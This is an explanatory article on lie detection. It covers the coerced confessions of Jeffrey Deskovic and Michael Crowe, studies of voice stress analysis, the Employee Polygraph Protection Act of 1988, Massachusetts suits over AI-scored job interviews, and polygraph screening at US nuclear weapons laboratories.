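In November 1989 someone raped and killed Angela Correa, a 15-year-old in Peekskill, New York. Detectives became interested in her classmate Jeffrey Deskovic, aged 16, because he seemed unusually upset at her wake and matched a police profile of the killer that later proved wrong in almost every respect. Deskovic had started his own investigation and shared his notes with the detectives, who encouraged him. In January the district attorney's office twice told the detectives that they had too little evidence to arrest him. The detectives then asked him to take a polygraph test, and he agreed because he thought passing would give him a bigger part in the investigation.

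On 25 January 1990, a school day, detectives drove Deskovic to a polygraph office in another town without telling his mother. *Report on the Conviction of Jeffrey Deskovic* (Snyder, McQuillan et al., 2007), which the district attorney's office commissioned, found that he spent eight hours in a 10-by-10-foot room and that the examiner, sheriff's investigator Daniel Stephens, openly aimed to get a confession. Detectives listened from the next room but recorded nothing. They had taped parts of earlier interviews but testified that they had left their recorders behind that day.

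The fullest account of the session is in *Deskovic v. City of Peekskill* (2012), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The court was deciding whether Deskovic's lawsuit against Stephens could go to trial, so it took disputed facts in Deskovic's favour, and it let the case proceed. Stephens estimated that his part of the session lasted six hours, and Deskovic said eight. Deskovic had coffee but no food. He said that Stephens yelled at him, accused him of murder, and finally told him that he had failed the test and had admitted the killing through the results. According to Deskovic, Stephens said, "All we want you to do is verbalize it." Detective Thomas McIntyre then questioned him for two more hours and, by Deskovic's account, promised him leniency and warned that other officers wanted to harm him. Deskovic confessed, and by the end he was sobbing on the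 floor in a fetal position.

Deskovic's expert witness was Charles Honts, whose 2021 analysis is one of the main defences of the polygraph. Honts wrote that an average test takes 90 minutes, and that Stephens had trained in a better method but used a fringe one that was especially likely to fail innocent people. He considered the test a ploy to get a confession. Error rates from properly conducted tests are therefore a poor guide to sessions like this one.

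Five weeks after the confession, the FBI laboratory reported that the semen found in Correa's body was not Deskovic's. A grand jury had already indicted him. The prosecutor told the trial jury that the semen probably came from a consensual partner, although there was no evidence that she had one. The jury convicted Deskovic, and in 1994 an appeals court called the evidence against him "overwhelming." In 2006 a new DNA analysis matched Steven Cunningham, who was serving a life sentence for murdering another Peekskill woman three years after Correa's death. Deskovic left prison that September, after sixteen years.

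Before 2006, a researcher collecting polygraph charts confirmed by confessions would have counted this test as a correct result. Critics of the polygraph's field studies describe this bias.

In 2014 a federal jury awarded Deskovic $41.65 million and found Stephens liable for conspiring to coerce a confession and fabricating evidence, according to NSB, Deskovic's law firm. A pretrial agreement with the county limited his payout from that award to $10 million, The Village Voice reported in *Jury Awards Upstate Man $41 Million for 16-Year Wrongful Imprisonment*. Including settlements, he received $21.9 million, according to Prison Legal News' *Exonerated New York Prisoner Recovers $21.9 Million in Damages* (2016).

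### Michael Crowe

In January 1998 someone stabbed 12-year-old Stephanie Crowe to death in her bedroom in Escondido, California. The police placed her brother Michael, who was 14, in a children's shelter and interviewed him four times in three days. They videotaped the interrogations, so what they said to him is much less in doubt than in Deskovic's case. *Crowe v. Wrisley*, a 2010 ruling by the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court, reproduces long passages of the interrogations.

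The third interview lasted more than three hours. Christopher McDonough, a detective from a neighbouring force, brought a computer voice stress analyser, a program that looks for signs of stress in a person's speech. He told Michael that the government had controlled the device for a long time because it was so accurate. After a series of yes-or-no questions, he said the test had shown "some deception on some of the questions" and asked whether Michael might be blocking something out in his subconscious. Another detective, Ralph Claytor, said the police had found blood in Michael's room and knew who the killer was. He then suggested that Michael had killed his sister and forgotten it. By the end, Michael was asking how he could have done it without remembering.

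The fourth interview, the next day, lasted more than six hours. The detectives talked about a "good Michael" and a "bad Michael" and told him he would get help if he confessed and go to jail if he made them prove it. Michael warned them that what he was about to say was "a complete lie," then said he had stabbed his sister three times. He could not say where he had got the knife or what he had done with it. His last statement on the subject was closer to an internalized confession. He said he thought he had done it, but knew this only because she was dead and the evidence showed it.

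McDonough used the device on two of Michael's friends as well. He told Aaron Houser, 15, that it showed Aaron was definitely involved, but Aaron held out through nine and a half hours of questioning. Joshua Treadway's interrogation lasted thirteen and a half hours, and McDonough started using the analyser on him around three in the morning. Joshua eventually said that Aaron had given him the murder weapon, and McDonough told him that he had "passed." If McDonough reported the results honestly, the device failed two boys who were telling the truth and passed a third who was making a false accusation.

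Prosecutors used the boys' statements to get indictments, and Aaron and Joshua spent months in jail. In December 1998 a judge threw out most of the statements, including Michael's confession, which the judge found the police had coerced. A month later a laboratory found Stephanie's blood on the shirt of Richard Tuite, a homeless man whom neighbours had reported on the night of the murder. The police had held the shirt since the day after the killing. Prosecutors dropped the case against the boys. A jury convicted Tuite of voluntary manslaughter in 2004, but a federal court overturned the conviction, and a second jury acquitted him in 2013.

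The appeals court ruled that the interrogations of Michael and Aaron shocked the conscience, which is the legal threshold for this kind of constitutional violation. It also ruled that "psychological torture" was a fair description. The Crowe family settled with the two cities in 2011 for $7.25 million. A judge had allowed the three boys to sue the company that made the analyser, as Teri Figueroa reported in *Crowe Family Can Sue Makers of Lie-Detector Test*.

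### How well voice stress analysis works

Sellers of voice stress analysis say that the stress of lying changes tiny tremors in the voice, which their software measures and plots on a graph. Most claim to detect only the tremors, not the lies themselves. The theory shares the polygraph's main weakness, because truthful people also feel stress when accused. But the software is cheaper, needs no sensors on the body, and works on recordings and telephone calls, advantages that later attracted agencies that check benefit claims. One manufacturer said that more than 1,400 American police agencies used its product, at an average cost of $11,500 for equipment and training, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008).

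In *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) tested two programs, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) and the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), the type used on Michael Crowe. Earlier studies had mostly used volunteers who had nothing to lose if caught lying, but the researchers interviewed 319 recently arrested men in the Oklahoma County jail. They asked about marijuana use in the past 30 days and cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP use in the past 72 hours, then took urine samples, which showed who had lied. The makers of both programs approved the questions.

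Averaged over the five drugs, the programs flagged 15 percent of the lies and 8.5 percent of the truthful answers. LVA caught 21 percent of the lies and CVSA 8 percent, and the researchers put overall accuracy at about the level of a coin toss. They also had the companies' own certified examiners read the output. Pooling the answers for all the drugs gives these results:

| Program and reader | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
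|---|---|---|
| CVSA, interviewers with a week's training | 16 of 81 (20%) | 10% |
| CVSA, company examiner | 7 of 36 (19%) | 27% |
| LVA, interviewers with a week's training | 10 of 67 (15%) | 5% |
| LVA, company examiners | 3 of 68 (4%) | 7% |

The interviewers flagged lies somewhat more often than truthful answers, but the more experienced examiners flagged truthful answers more often than lies, which is hard to explain if the graphs contain useful information about lying. The CVSA examiner also declined to judge about half of the output because of sound problems. The interviewers classified 83 percent of CVSA answers correctly, but assuming that every answer was true would have been correct 90 percent of the time.

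Admitting drug use to a researcher is much less frightening than facing a murder accusation, as a defender of the technology could point out, but the study gives no reason to think that the software can tell a liar's stress from a frightened innocent person's.

### Belief in the machine

The jail study also suggested that the software made people more honest. In a similar survey at the same jail in 2003, without the software, 49 of the 122 men who tested positive for drugs (40 percent) had denied using any. When interviewers said that a computer program would detect deceptive answers, only 30 of 215 (14 percent) did so. Among cocaine users, however, the share who lied fell only from 52 to 46 percent.

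People tend to answer more honestly when they believe a machine can detect lies, which psychologists call the bogus pipeline effect. The name comes from experiments in the 1970s in which researchers attached volunteers to an impressive-looking fake machine and told them it could read their real attitudes. In one of the first, by Harold Sigall and Richard Page in 1971, white students attached to the machine described Black Americans less favourably than students who only filled in ratings.

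The jail comparison is weaker evidence than those experiments because the men were not randomly assigned to the two surveys. The surveys also differed in length, with the earlier one taking 20 minutes and the later one five. A more serious limitation for police work is that the comparison includes only men who had used drugs, so it cannot show whether belief in the machine also leads innocent people to make false admissions.

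Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, tested how false evidence affects innocent people. Students typed letters that an accomplice of the experimenters read aloud, either slowly or quickly. The experimenter had warned the students not to press the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter falsely accused them of pressing the key. In half of the sessions, the accomplice said she had seen the student do it. Among students who typed slowly and faced no witness, 35 percent signed a confession. Among those who typed quickly and faced the false witness, all signed, 65 percent later told someone else that they were guilty, and 35 percent made up details of how it had happened.

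Pressing a wrong key without noticing is far easier than killing someone without noticing, so these percentages do not show how often murder suspects would confess. But higher stakes do not remove the effect. In a similar experiment, several students confessed even after hearing that they would have to pay hundreds of dollars for a new computer. The police who interrogated Michael Crowe also gave him a reason why he might not know what he had done, which a murder accusation normally lacks. McDonough asked about Crowe's subconscious immediately after the failed test.

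### The police case, and telling true confessions from false ones

Police who use lie tests argue that the tests clear innocent suspects and lead guilty ones to confess. The first claim has some merit. Suppose detectives have ten suspects, one of them guilty, and the polygraph performs as well as Honts and colleagues estimate. On average, between seven and eight of the nine innocent suspects would pass, and the guilty one would fail 88 percent of the time. The list would shrink to two or three names, which could save weeks of work. But about 60 percent of the suspects who failed would be innocent, so an interrogator who treated every failure as proof of guilt would usually be questioning the wrong person.

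Confessions after failed tests are common, but counting them does not show how many are true. Stephens's personnel file contained letters from police supervisors thanking him for tests that had ended in confessions. In one, a Peekskill lieutenant wrote that Stephens had confirmed Deskovic's deception and that the police could not have solved the case without him.

The suspect's knowledge of the crime is better evidence. If he leads the police to a weapon they had not found, the confession is very likely true. Repeating facts that the police already have is weaker evidence, because he may have learned them elsewhere. Prosecutors argued that only the killer could have drawn Deskovic's map of three crime scenes or known about a note that Correa had written to a boy at school. Snyder and colleagues thought he had probably learned these things from local talk and his own visits to the park, which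 the police had reopened after six hours. But they could not rule out that detectives had told him.

A complete recording of an interrogation shows who mentioned each detail first. When detectives asked Michael how Stephanie had died, he said he assumed it was a knife because they had asked him what he had done with one. Jurors in Deskovic's case had no recording of his confession and had to rely on police testimony. About 30 states now require police to record at least some interrogations of suspects in custody, according to Kassin and colleagues. To judge interrogation after failed tests as a whole, researchers would also need to follow everyone who failed, including those who never confessed, and check whether they were guilty using DNA or other evidence gathered independently of the test.

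### The law on lying to suspects

American police may generally lie to suspects about the evidence. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld a confession made after police falsely told the suspect that his cousin had confessed. To decide whether a confession was voluntary, judges consider all the circumstances, including the suspect's age, the length of the questioning, and any threats or promises. They seldom exclude confessions because of psychological tactics alone, according to Kassin and colleagues.

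New York courts allow police trickery, including the deceptive use of a polygraph, unless it is fundamentally unfair or comes with a promise or threat that could produce a false confession. According to the New York Appellate Digest, misuse of a polygraph is one factor in deciding whether police coerced a suspect. These standards are hard to apply when nobody recorded the interrogation. In Deskovic's criminal case, the trial judge found the tactics lawful, and the appeals court found nothing in the record to suggest they could have induced a false confession.

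Courts are supposed to take more care with minors, and the ruling in the Crowe case relied on that principle. According to SCOTUSblog's *McDonough v. Crowe*, McDonough asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether accepted techniques such as lying become coercion when police use them on a minor. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2011, which left the question open for most of the country.

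In 2021, Illinois and Oregon passed the first state laws against deceiving minors in interrogations, and several other states have followed. Under the Illinois law, courts presume that a minor's confession is inadmissible if an officer obtained it by deception, which includes knowingly making false statements about the evidence. Kassin and colleagues want to ban false evidence in interrogations of adults as well.

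These laws cover an officer who invents a failed test, but probably not one who truthfully reports a failed result from an unreliable machine. California's law, in force since July 2024, goes further by defining deception to include misrepresenting the accuracy of the facts. A court could apply that definition to McDonough's claim that the government had kept control of the analyser because it was so accurate. The definition would be harder to apply to an examiner who believes in the machine and says only that the suspect failed.

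## The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988

In the mid-1980s, people applying for grocery store jobs in the United States often had to take a lie-detector test or give up the job, although a murder suspect could refuse one. According to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, private employers by then gave more polygraph tests than all police forces and intelligence agencies combined. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 made most polygraph tests by private employers illegal. It remains the main federal limit on lie detectors, and it applies only to private employers.

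### Testing at work before the Act

Members of Congress usually said that employers gave about two million polygraph tests a year, but nobody had counted. William Scheve, president of the American Polygraph Association, told a Senate hearing in June 1987 that people had attributed the figure to his association, which had no records to support it. He said nobody could know the number because there was no central register of tests. His testimony appears in *Polygraphs in the Workplace* (1987), published by the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources.

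Polygraph testing had grown. *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (Cullen, 1990) cites a federal commission's estimate that only 300,000 people took polygraph tests in 1974, and a 1978 study in which half of commercial banks, fast-food restaurants and retailers used the polygraph.

About 70 percent of workplace tests were for job applicants, 15 percent were random checks on current staff, and only 15 percent concerned a specific incident, according to the Senate committee's report on the bill, *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988). Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican who co-sponsored the bill, listed bank tellers, miners, grocery clerks, truck drivers and exterminators among the people tested.

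Most examiners who screened applicants used the old format, which compares reactions to relevant questions with reactions to neutral ones. David Raskin, a University of Utah psychologist who considered the polygraph fairly accurate in criminal cases, put this format's accuracy at about 70 percent. He told the committee's 1986 hearing, published as *Polygraph Protection Act of 1985* (1986), that typical questions included "Have you ever cheated an employer?" and "Have you ever committed an undetected crime?" Examiners in criminal cases would use questions like these as comparison questions. Some tests lasted only 15 minutes. F. Lee Bailey, a famous defence lawyer who supported the polygraph, said it was a misnomer to call these polygraph tests.

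Some questions had little to do with honesty. The Coors brewery asked applicants whether they were Communists, whether they had ever been involved with homosexuals, and how much they owed on their homes. Robert Abrams, the attorney general of New York, said that examiners also asked about religion, marriage and psychiatric history, and passed the answers on to employers who could not legally have asked for them.

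People who failed or refused a lie-detector test could lose their jobs without any other evidence against them. Patricia DeFiore had worked at a New York department store for eight years when it fired her for refusing a test, although her supervisor said he knew she had stolen nothing. Another store picked two women at random to be tested, one with 12½ years' service and the other with 23. Both failed. The store fired them and would not show them the examiner's report.

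Raskin described how a polygraph test could lead to dismissal over trivial admissions. After a series of thefts from a discount store in Florida, an examiner tested ten employees and judged them all truthful. An assistant manager who had moved to a nearby store then failed two tests. Under questioning, he signed a confession that included borrowing 35 cents for a day, keeping a dollar he had found on the floor, and taking a safety pin to fix his trousers so that he could serve customers. The company fired him for these breaches of policy. Another man later failed a test and confessed to a new theft from the same safe, and it became obvious that he had committed the earlier thefts too. The assistant manager sued and settled for $250,000.

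Raskin thought that screening penalised candour. Applicants who admitted small lapses lost the job, while serious thieves had every reason to keep denying everything.

### The estimate of 400,000 workers harmed

Supporters of the Act often said that polygraph tests wrongly branded 400,000 honest workers as liars each year. The number came from Abrams's testimony in June 1987. He took an average false positive rate of 19 percent from a 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress, and multiplied it by "nearly 2 million" tests. He rounded the result, about 380,000, up to 400,000 and called it a minimum. The Senate committee repeated the figure without naming him and added that all these people suffered consequences at work.

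The calculation has other weaknesses besides the uncertain number of tests. Abrams applied the false positive rate to everyone tested, although it describes only truthful people. If one in five of those tested had been lying, the same method would give about 304,000. The 19 percent was an average from ten studies of criminal cases, in which the rate ranged from zero to 75 percent. Examiners in those studies used the comparison question test, but applicants usually faced a cruder test, so the true rate may well have been higher. On the other hand, some employers presumably ignored a failed test.

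Other estimates given to Congress varied widely:

| Source | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch, 1986 | Not stated | At least 50,000 people branded liars a year |
| Raskin, 1986 | One in five people tested is lying; 20 percent of truthful people fail | 160,000 false accusations per million tests |
| AFL-CIO, 1987 | 10 percent of two million tests are wrong | At least 200,000 people a year |
| Abrams, 1987 | 19 percent of nearly two million tests | At least 400,000 people a year |
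| Senate committee, 1988 | Range of estimates it had received | 100,000 to 300,000 fewer people wrongly denied work under the bill |

The committee's estimate of the bill's effect was therefore lower than the figure in its introduction. A total in the low hundreds of thousands is plausible if employers really gave two million tests, but nobody checked how many of the people who failed had told the truth or lost work.

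Scheve argued that false positives were rare in practice. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tested 13,595 people since 1981 and found only 17 deceptive. Senator Edward Kennedy, the committee's chairman, asked why private examiners failed so many more, and Scheve later wrote that the country had more thieves and drug users than spies. That may be part of the answer, but an examiner can also avoid false positives by failing almost nobody, and the agency's figures don't show how many liars passed.

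### What the 1983 assessment found

A House committee requested the Office of Technology Assessment's report because the Reagan administration planned to test many more federal employees, both to trace leaks and to screen people with access to secrets. The office had not set out to study private employers such as shops and banks.

The assessors found ten field studies of criminal investigations that met minimum scientific standards. On average, examiners correctly identified 86.3 percent of guilty people and 76 percent of innocent ones, with inconclusive results counted as errors. The results varied so much that the assessors declined to give a single accuracy figure. They concluded that the comparison question test did better than chance in criminal cases, with error rates that "could be considered significant."

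The assessors found almost no relevant research on screening. One study showed that different examiners read the same charts consistently, which does not show that the readings were right. In another, examiners detected 75 percent of deceptive responses, but the people tested were students in a mock job application. FBI rules prohibited using the polygraph on large groups of suspects. The assessors warned that results from one type of test did not carry over to another, so employers could not rely on the criminal studies to defend screening.

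Employers were rejecting people based on these tests, so it was reasonable to expect them to have some evidence that the tests worked, even though a lack of studies does not prove that a test fails. The Congressional Research Service (1985) reported that there were still no studies of the polygraph's reliability in the workplace, and the Senate committee found no credible ones before it voted in 1988.

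### The argument in Congress

Unions and civil liberties groups wanted a ban. The American Civil Liberties Union said it had received 999 complaints about polygraph testing in 21 states where licensing boards reported 35. The AFL-CIO argued that commercial examiners had a financial reason to fail people, since each rejected applicant meant another test to sell. John Beary, speaking for the American Medical Association, said the machine worked as an "electronic scarecrow," frightening naive people into confessing whether or not it was plugged in.

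Retailers and drug companies replied that they had to protect themselves against theft. William Zierden, an executive of the electronics chain Circuit City who spoke for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said crime cost businesses between $40 billion and $200 billion a year. He said that thieves took about $1 billion in drugs from the pharmaceutical industry each year, and that stolen legal drugs killed or injured twice as many people as illicit ones. He argued that background checks were slow and expensive, while a polygraph test was quick. Stephen Markman opposed the House bill on behalf of the Justice Department.

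Scheve's best evidence was that the Florida State Police rejected 60 percent of the 2,711 applicants it tested between 1980 and 1985, often after they made serious admissions during the test. He also argued that without the polygraph, employers would favour people with long work histories and local connections, which could hurt minority applicants. His association supported a rival House bill that would set federal standards for examiners, require them to show their questions in advance, and stop employers from firing anyone solely on an examiner's opinion.

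It was unclear whether collecting admissions reduced theft. According to a 1982 study for the Justice Department, estimates of losses from employee theft seldom rose above "alarmist rhetoric," and people's admissions of past thefts outside work were of little use in predicting their behavior on the job. A House subcommittee asked industries that wanted exemptions for evidence that theft was worse in states that restricted testing, and they supplied none. This is only weak evidence that the polygraph didn't deter thieves, since nobody had good theft data for any state, but the employers had the records.

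Senator Strom Thurmond, who opposed the bill, said the states were already dealing with the problem. Twelve states and the District of Columbia prohibited most private employers from requiring or requesting a test, and ten more let employers request a test but not require one. Some employers, however, got around these laws by sending New Jersey workers to New York for testing, or by hiring people in New York and quickly transferring them. New Jersey prosecuted six such cases in two years, but Abrams said many more went undetected.

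Senator Dan Quayle, another opponent, had no faith in the polygraph but objected to federal control of hiring. He also pointed out a double standard in the bill, which treated the polygraph as unreliable "except where screening is important." The committee answered that the Constitution already protected government employees from unreasonable tests, but not private ones. That difference explains why private workers needed a law more urgently, but it does not show that the polygraph works better for governments. The 1983 assessment had examined government testing, and its criticisms applied most directly to the security programmes that Congress exempted.

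In November 1987 the House voted 254 to 158 for a ban that exempted two industries. The Senate committee's version banned screening tests but allowed tests about specific incidents under strict conditions. Several trade groups that had fought the House bill, including those for bankers, grocers and restaurants, endorsed this version. The Senate approved its bill by 69 votes to 27 in March 1988. The final Act combined the Senate's approach with exemptions for the security and drug industries. It became law on 27 June and took effect six months later.

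### What the Act prohibits

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* defines a lie detector as a polygraph, voice stress analyser or similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion about a person's honesty. The Senate committee wanted the definition to cover future devices that companies might sell as lie detectors. Only polygraphs qualify for the exemptions open to private employers, so these employers may not use voice analysers. Police could still use them, and detectives in Escondido used one on Michael Crowe in 1998.

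An employer may not require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie-detector test. Banning requests matters because few people who need a job feel free to refuse. An employer also may not ask about earlier test results, or punish anyone for refusing or failing a test. Workers cannot sign these rights away in a contract.

The Labor Department can fine an employer that breaks the law. Congress set the maximum at $10,000, and adjustments for inflation have since raised it to more than $25,000. Workers and applicants can also sue within three years to be hired, reinstated or compensated for lost pay. States can set stricter rules for private employers, and unions can negotiate them.

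| Exemption | Whom it allows the employer or agency to test | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local governments | Their own staff and applicants | None under the Act |
| Federal intelligence and counterintelligence work | Certain contractors, consultants and their employees | None under the Act |
| Armoured car, alarm and guard companies | Applicants who would protect sensitive facilities, money or valuables | A result or refusal cannot be the sole reason for rejection |
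| Makers and sellers of controlled drugs | Applicants with direct access to the drugs; current staff when investigating misconduct involving them | A result or refusal cannot be the sole reason for action |
| Any private employer investigating a specific loss | Current employees with access whom it reasonably suspects | Action requires additional supporting evidence |

### One theft investigation, step by step

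If a tray of rings disappears from a locked stockroom in a jewellery shop, the manager can consider a polygraph test because there is an identifiable loss and an ongoing investigation. If the shop has only noticed that its stock seems to be shrinking, it cannot use this exemption because it has no specific incident to describe.

Six employees have a key to the stockroom, so the manager may not test the other 34. Having a key is also not enough to justify a test. The Senate committee wanted "reasonable suspicion" to require a further fact that points to a particular employee, such as a discrepancy in that person's account. One keyholder, Anna, says she went home at six, but the alarm log shows that she used her code at eight. The manager may ask Anna to take a test but may not ask the other five just to rule them out.

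Before the test, the manager must give Anna a signed statement describing the missing rings, her access to them and the reason for suspecting her. She must also get written notice of the time and place, how the test works, whether anyone will be watching through a camera or mirror, and her right to consult a lawyer or employee representative before each phase of the test. She signs a notice explaining that the shop cannot make the test a condition of employment and that anything she says may be used against her. She sees the questions in advance.

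The examiner must spend at least 90 minutes on the test and may not do more than five in a day. The examiner may not ask about religion, race, politics, sex or union membership, and Anna can stop the test at any time. If a doctor has certified that she has a condition that might distort her reactions, the examiner may not test her. Afterwards, the examiner writes an opinion based only on the charts and may not recommend whether to fire her.

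If Anna fails, the manager must interview her again and give her the examiner's opinion, the questions and the charts before taking any action against her. The shop cannot fire her solely for failing or refusing the test; it needs additional supporting evidence. But the evidence that justified asking her to take the test can count, so the alarm log that made the manager suspicious may be enough to make the dismissal legal. Anything she admits during the session can also count. Her right to refuse is therefore much weaker than a job applicant's, because the shop may not even ask an applicant to take the test.

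Requiring suspicion makes the result more informative because it raises the share of tested employees who are guilty. If half of the employees tested under this exemption were guilty, 85 percent of failed tests would be correct at the error rates Honts and colleagues estimated. The suspicion has to be sound, though. An innocent employee who misremembers when she left work would face the same test, with the same risk of failing as any other innocent employee.

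Cullen called the exemption a maze that exposed employers to a serious risk of liability, and urged courts to interpret it broadly so that employers could still use the polygraph to investigate theft. The Senate committee, however, had wanted courts to read at least one of the exemption's conditions narrowly, the need for a specific loss.

### What happened to testing

The Act probably cut workplace testing sharply, but the exact drop is unknown because there was no reliable count beforehand and employers don't have to report the tests they still give. According to the committee, 85 percent of tests were for screening. If employers had been giving two million tests a year, 1.7 million of them were for screening, and the Act made those illegal except in exempt industries.

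Employers could still use written honesty questionnaires, which ask applicants about past dishonesty and their attitudes to theft. Congress left these out of the Act because it had heard few complaints about them. Quayle reasonably found this odd, since applicants who never learn why a questionnaire led to their rejection have little reason to complain. An estimated 5,000 to 6,000 businesses used the questionnaires by 1990, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990). Some had used them before the Act, so the total does not show how many switched from the polygraph.

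A questionnaire is cheaper and less frightening than a polygraph test, and it doesn't end in an interrogation, but it has the same base-rate problem when most applicants are honest.

### Baker v. CVS Health and AI-scored interviews

Massachusetts law defines a lie detector test more broadly, to include any device or "written examination" that an employer uses to help detect deception or verify truthfulness. Every job application must carry a notice that such tests are illegal. According to Littler's *Massachusetts Employers Include Lie Detector Notice*, the statute appears to provide for damages of $500 per violation, though courts have not settled who counts as an injured applicant.

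Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021. CVS had him record a video interview on HireVue's platform, which asked applicants questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" Software from another company, Affectiva, then analysed the recording. New England Biz Law Update's *Federal judge allows lawsuit against CVS to proceed* reports that the system scored facial expressions, eye contact and tone of voice to judge whether an applicant would fit in at the company. Baker alleged that HireVue had also advertised that it could help with "lie detection" and "screen out embellishers."

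Baker did not get the job and sued on behalf of all similar applicants. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, he said he would have refused the interview if he had known it was a lie detector test. CVS argued that applicants could not sue over a missing notice and that Baker had suffered no real harm. Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* in February 2024. She found it plausible that Baker had taken the interview because nobody had given him the notice.

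Saris decided only whether the claim about the notice could proceed, so the ruling did not establish that the software detected lies or that CVS had broken the law. According to Legal Dive, CVS reached a tentative settlement that July, which left the main question undecided. By then HireVue had stopped analysing video and audio, but its software still scored transcripts of applicants' answers. Dropping the facial analysis would not necessarily solve the legal problem, because a test can meet the Massachusetts definition without measuring anything about the body.

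More lawsuits followed, many of them over the missing notice alone. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that the law firm that had represented Baker filed two against retailers within two months of the settlement. By May 2025, Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) warned employers that class actions were increasing. These cases may get more employers to print the notice, but they don't test whether any hiring software is a lie detector.

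Two later cases do raise that question. Mozart Saint Cyr sued JPMorgan Chase over a HireVue interview, and a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), Saint Cyr had not alleged enough to suggest that the bank used the interview to assess truthfulness. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker’s Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026) reports that Judge William Young let Justin Korn's suit against Amazon continue in February 2026. Korn alleges that Amazon uses its Workstyle Assessment to look for "suspicious behavior," including fabrications, and that being flagged can affect future applications.

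The two cases differ in what each applicant could allege about the purpose of the test. The federal Act also defines a lie detector by its use. Software that scores an applicant's face for honesty could therefore fall under the 1988 ban, while software that scores it for enthusiasm probably would not, even though either could lead an employer to reject an honest applicant who looks nervous.

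## Polygraph screening at the US Energy Department's laboratories

When Congress banned most workplace lie-detector tests in 1988, it exempted government agencies and many of their contractors, including the scientists who design nuclear weapons. In 1999 Congress began requiring polygraph tests for thousands of people in the nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, then paid for a scientific review of the polygraph. The reviewers concluded that the tests were not accurate enough to screen staff.

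### Chinese espionage and the order to test

In 1998 American intelligence found evidence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear secrets from the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. That February, President Clinton ordered the department to strengthen its counterintelligence (its defences against foreign spies) and to consider polygraph screening. Until then the department had used the polygraph only to investigate specific events.

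Screening began in March 1999 with about 800 people. In May a House committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the advanced W88. In the autumn Congress made testing compulsory and extended it to about 13,000 people. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said in December that testing 800 would be enough, but the next year Congress added staff who handled certain intelligence material. More than 20,000 people could eventually have faced a test.

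The department used a comparison question test called the Test for Espionage and Sabotage. Examiners asked about spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorised foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government systems. They were not supposed to ask about drugs or private life. An examination took about two and a half hours if it raised no concerns, and several examiners checked the charts. Staff could refuse, but the department could then bar them from the position that required the test.

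Many scientists objected. In October 1999, a panel of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia wrote that "national security is likely to decrease" if the department introduced the tests, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Polygraph Policy*. Experts convened by the House intelligence committee in 2000 disagreed, calling the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence. They accepted that it was not precise and thought this was why scientists distrusted it.

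### Wen Ho Lee's charts

According to the National Research Council, the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos, led Congress to require screening. The FBI first gave him a polygraph test in 1984 over his contacts with Chinese representatives, and closed that case after he explained the contacts and passed. By late 1998 he was the main suspect in the loss of the W88 information.

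An examiner working for a department contractor tested Lee on 23 December 1998. In an interview before the test, Lee reportedly disclosed that two Chinese weapons scientists had visited his hotel room in Beijing in 1988 and that one had asked how the W88's first stage was detonated. Lee said he had replied that he did not know. The examiner then asked four questions, including "Have you ever committed espionage against the United States?" Lee answered no to all four.

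People who reviewed the results of this one test came to very different conclusions:

| Who reviewed the test | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The examiner | Truthful |
| Two reviewers at the department's test centre in Albuquerque | Truthful |
| Department supervisors, January 1999 | No opinion possible; they could not reproduce the original finding |
| The FBI's polygraph unit | Lee did not pass; "inconclusive if not deceptive" |
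| Richard Keifer, former head of the FBI's polygraph programme, 2000 | Among the most truthful scores he had ever seen |

In this scoring system, totals of about +3 or more count as truthful and totals of about −3 or less as deceptive. The score sheets reproduced in CBS News' *Lee Polygraph Scores* show no deceptive totals from the first three examiners. Keifer said that a single set of charts should never produce such a discrepancy and that somebody must have made an error. But CBS News did not have the charts, and the National Research Council's committee said nobody could interpret the conflicting accounts without them.

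The examiners' existing beliefs may have influenced them, as in the staged demonstration in which each examiner found a different employee guilty. The FBI's reviewers knew that Lee was the prime suspect. His case also shows how vague questions cause trouble in screening. Justice Department reviewers later doubted that the meaning of "espionage" was clear enough in the test, and thought the examiner should have asked Lee more about the hotel meeting.

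Officials acted on both results. Attkisson's *Wen Ho Lee's Problematic Polygraph* reports that after the pass, the laboratory's deputy director apologised to Lee and began arranging his return to his old division, and that the FBI's Albuquerque office told headquarters he did not seem to be the spy. Washington then stopped his return. The FBI tested him again on 10 February 1999, apparently with the older format that compares relevant questions with neutral ones. The examiner judged his answers deceptive on two questions and inconclusive on the other two.

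On 7 March an FBI agent told Lee at least 30 times that he had failed his polygraph tests. The agent also asked whether he wanted to go on professing his innocence like the Rosenbergs, the couple executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Lee did not confess to spying and said he was telling the truth.

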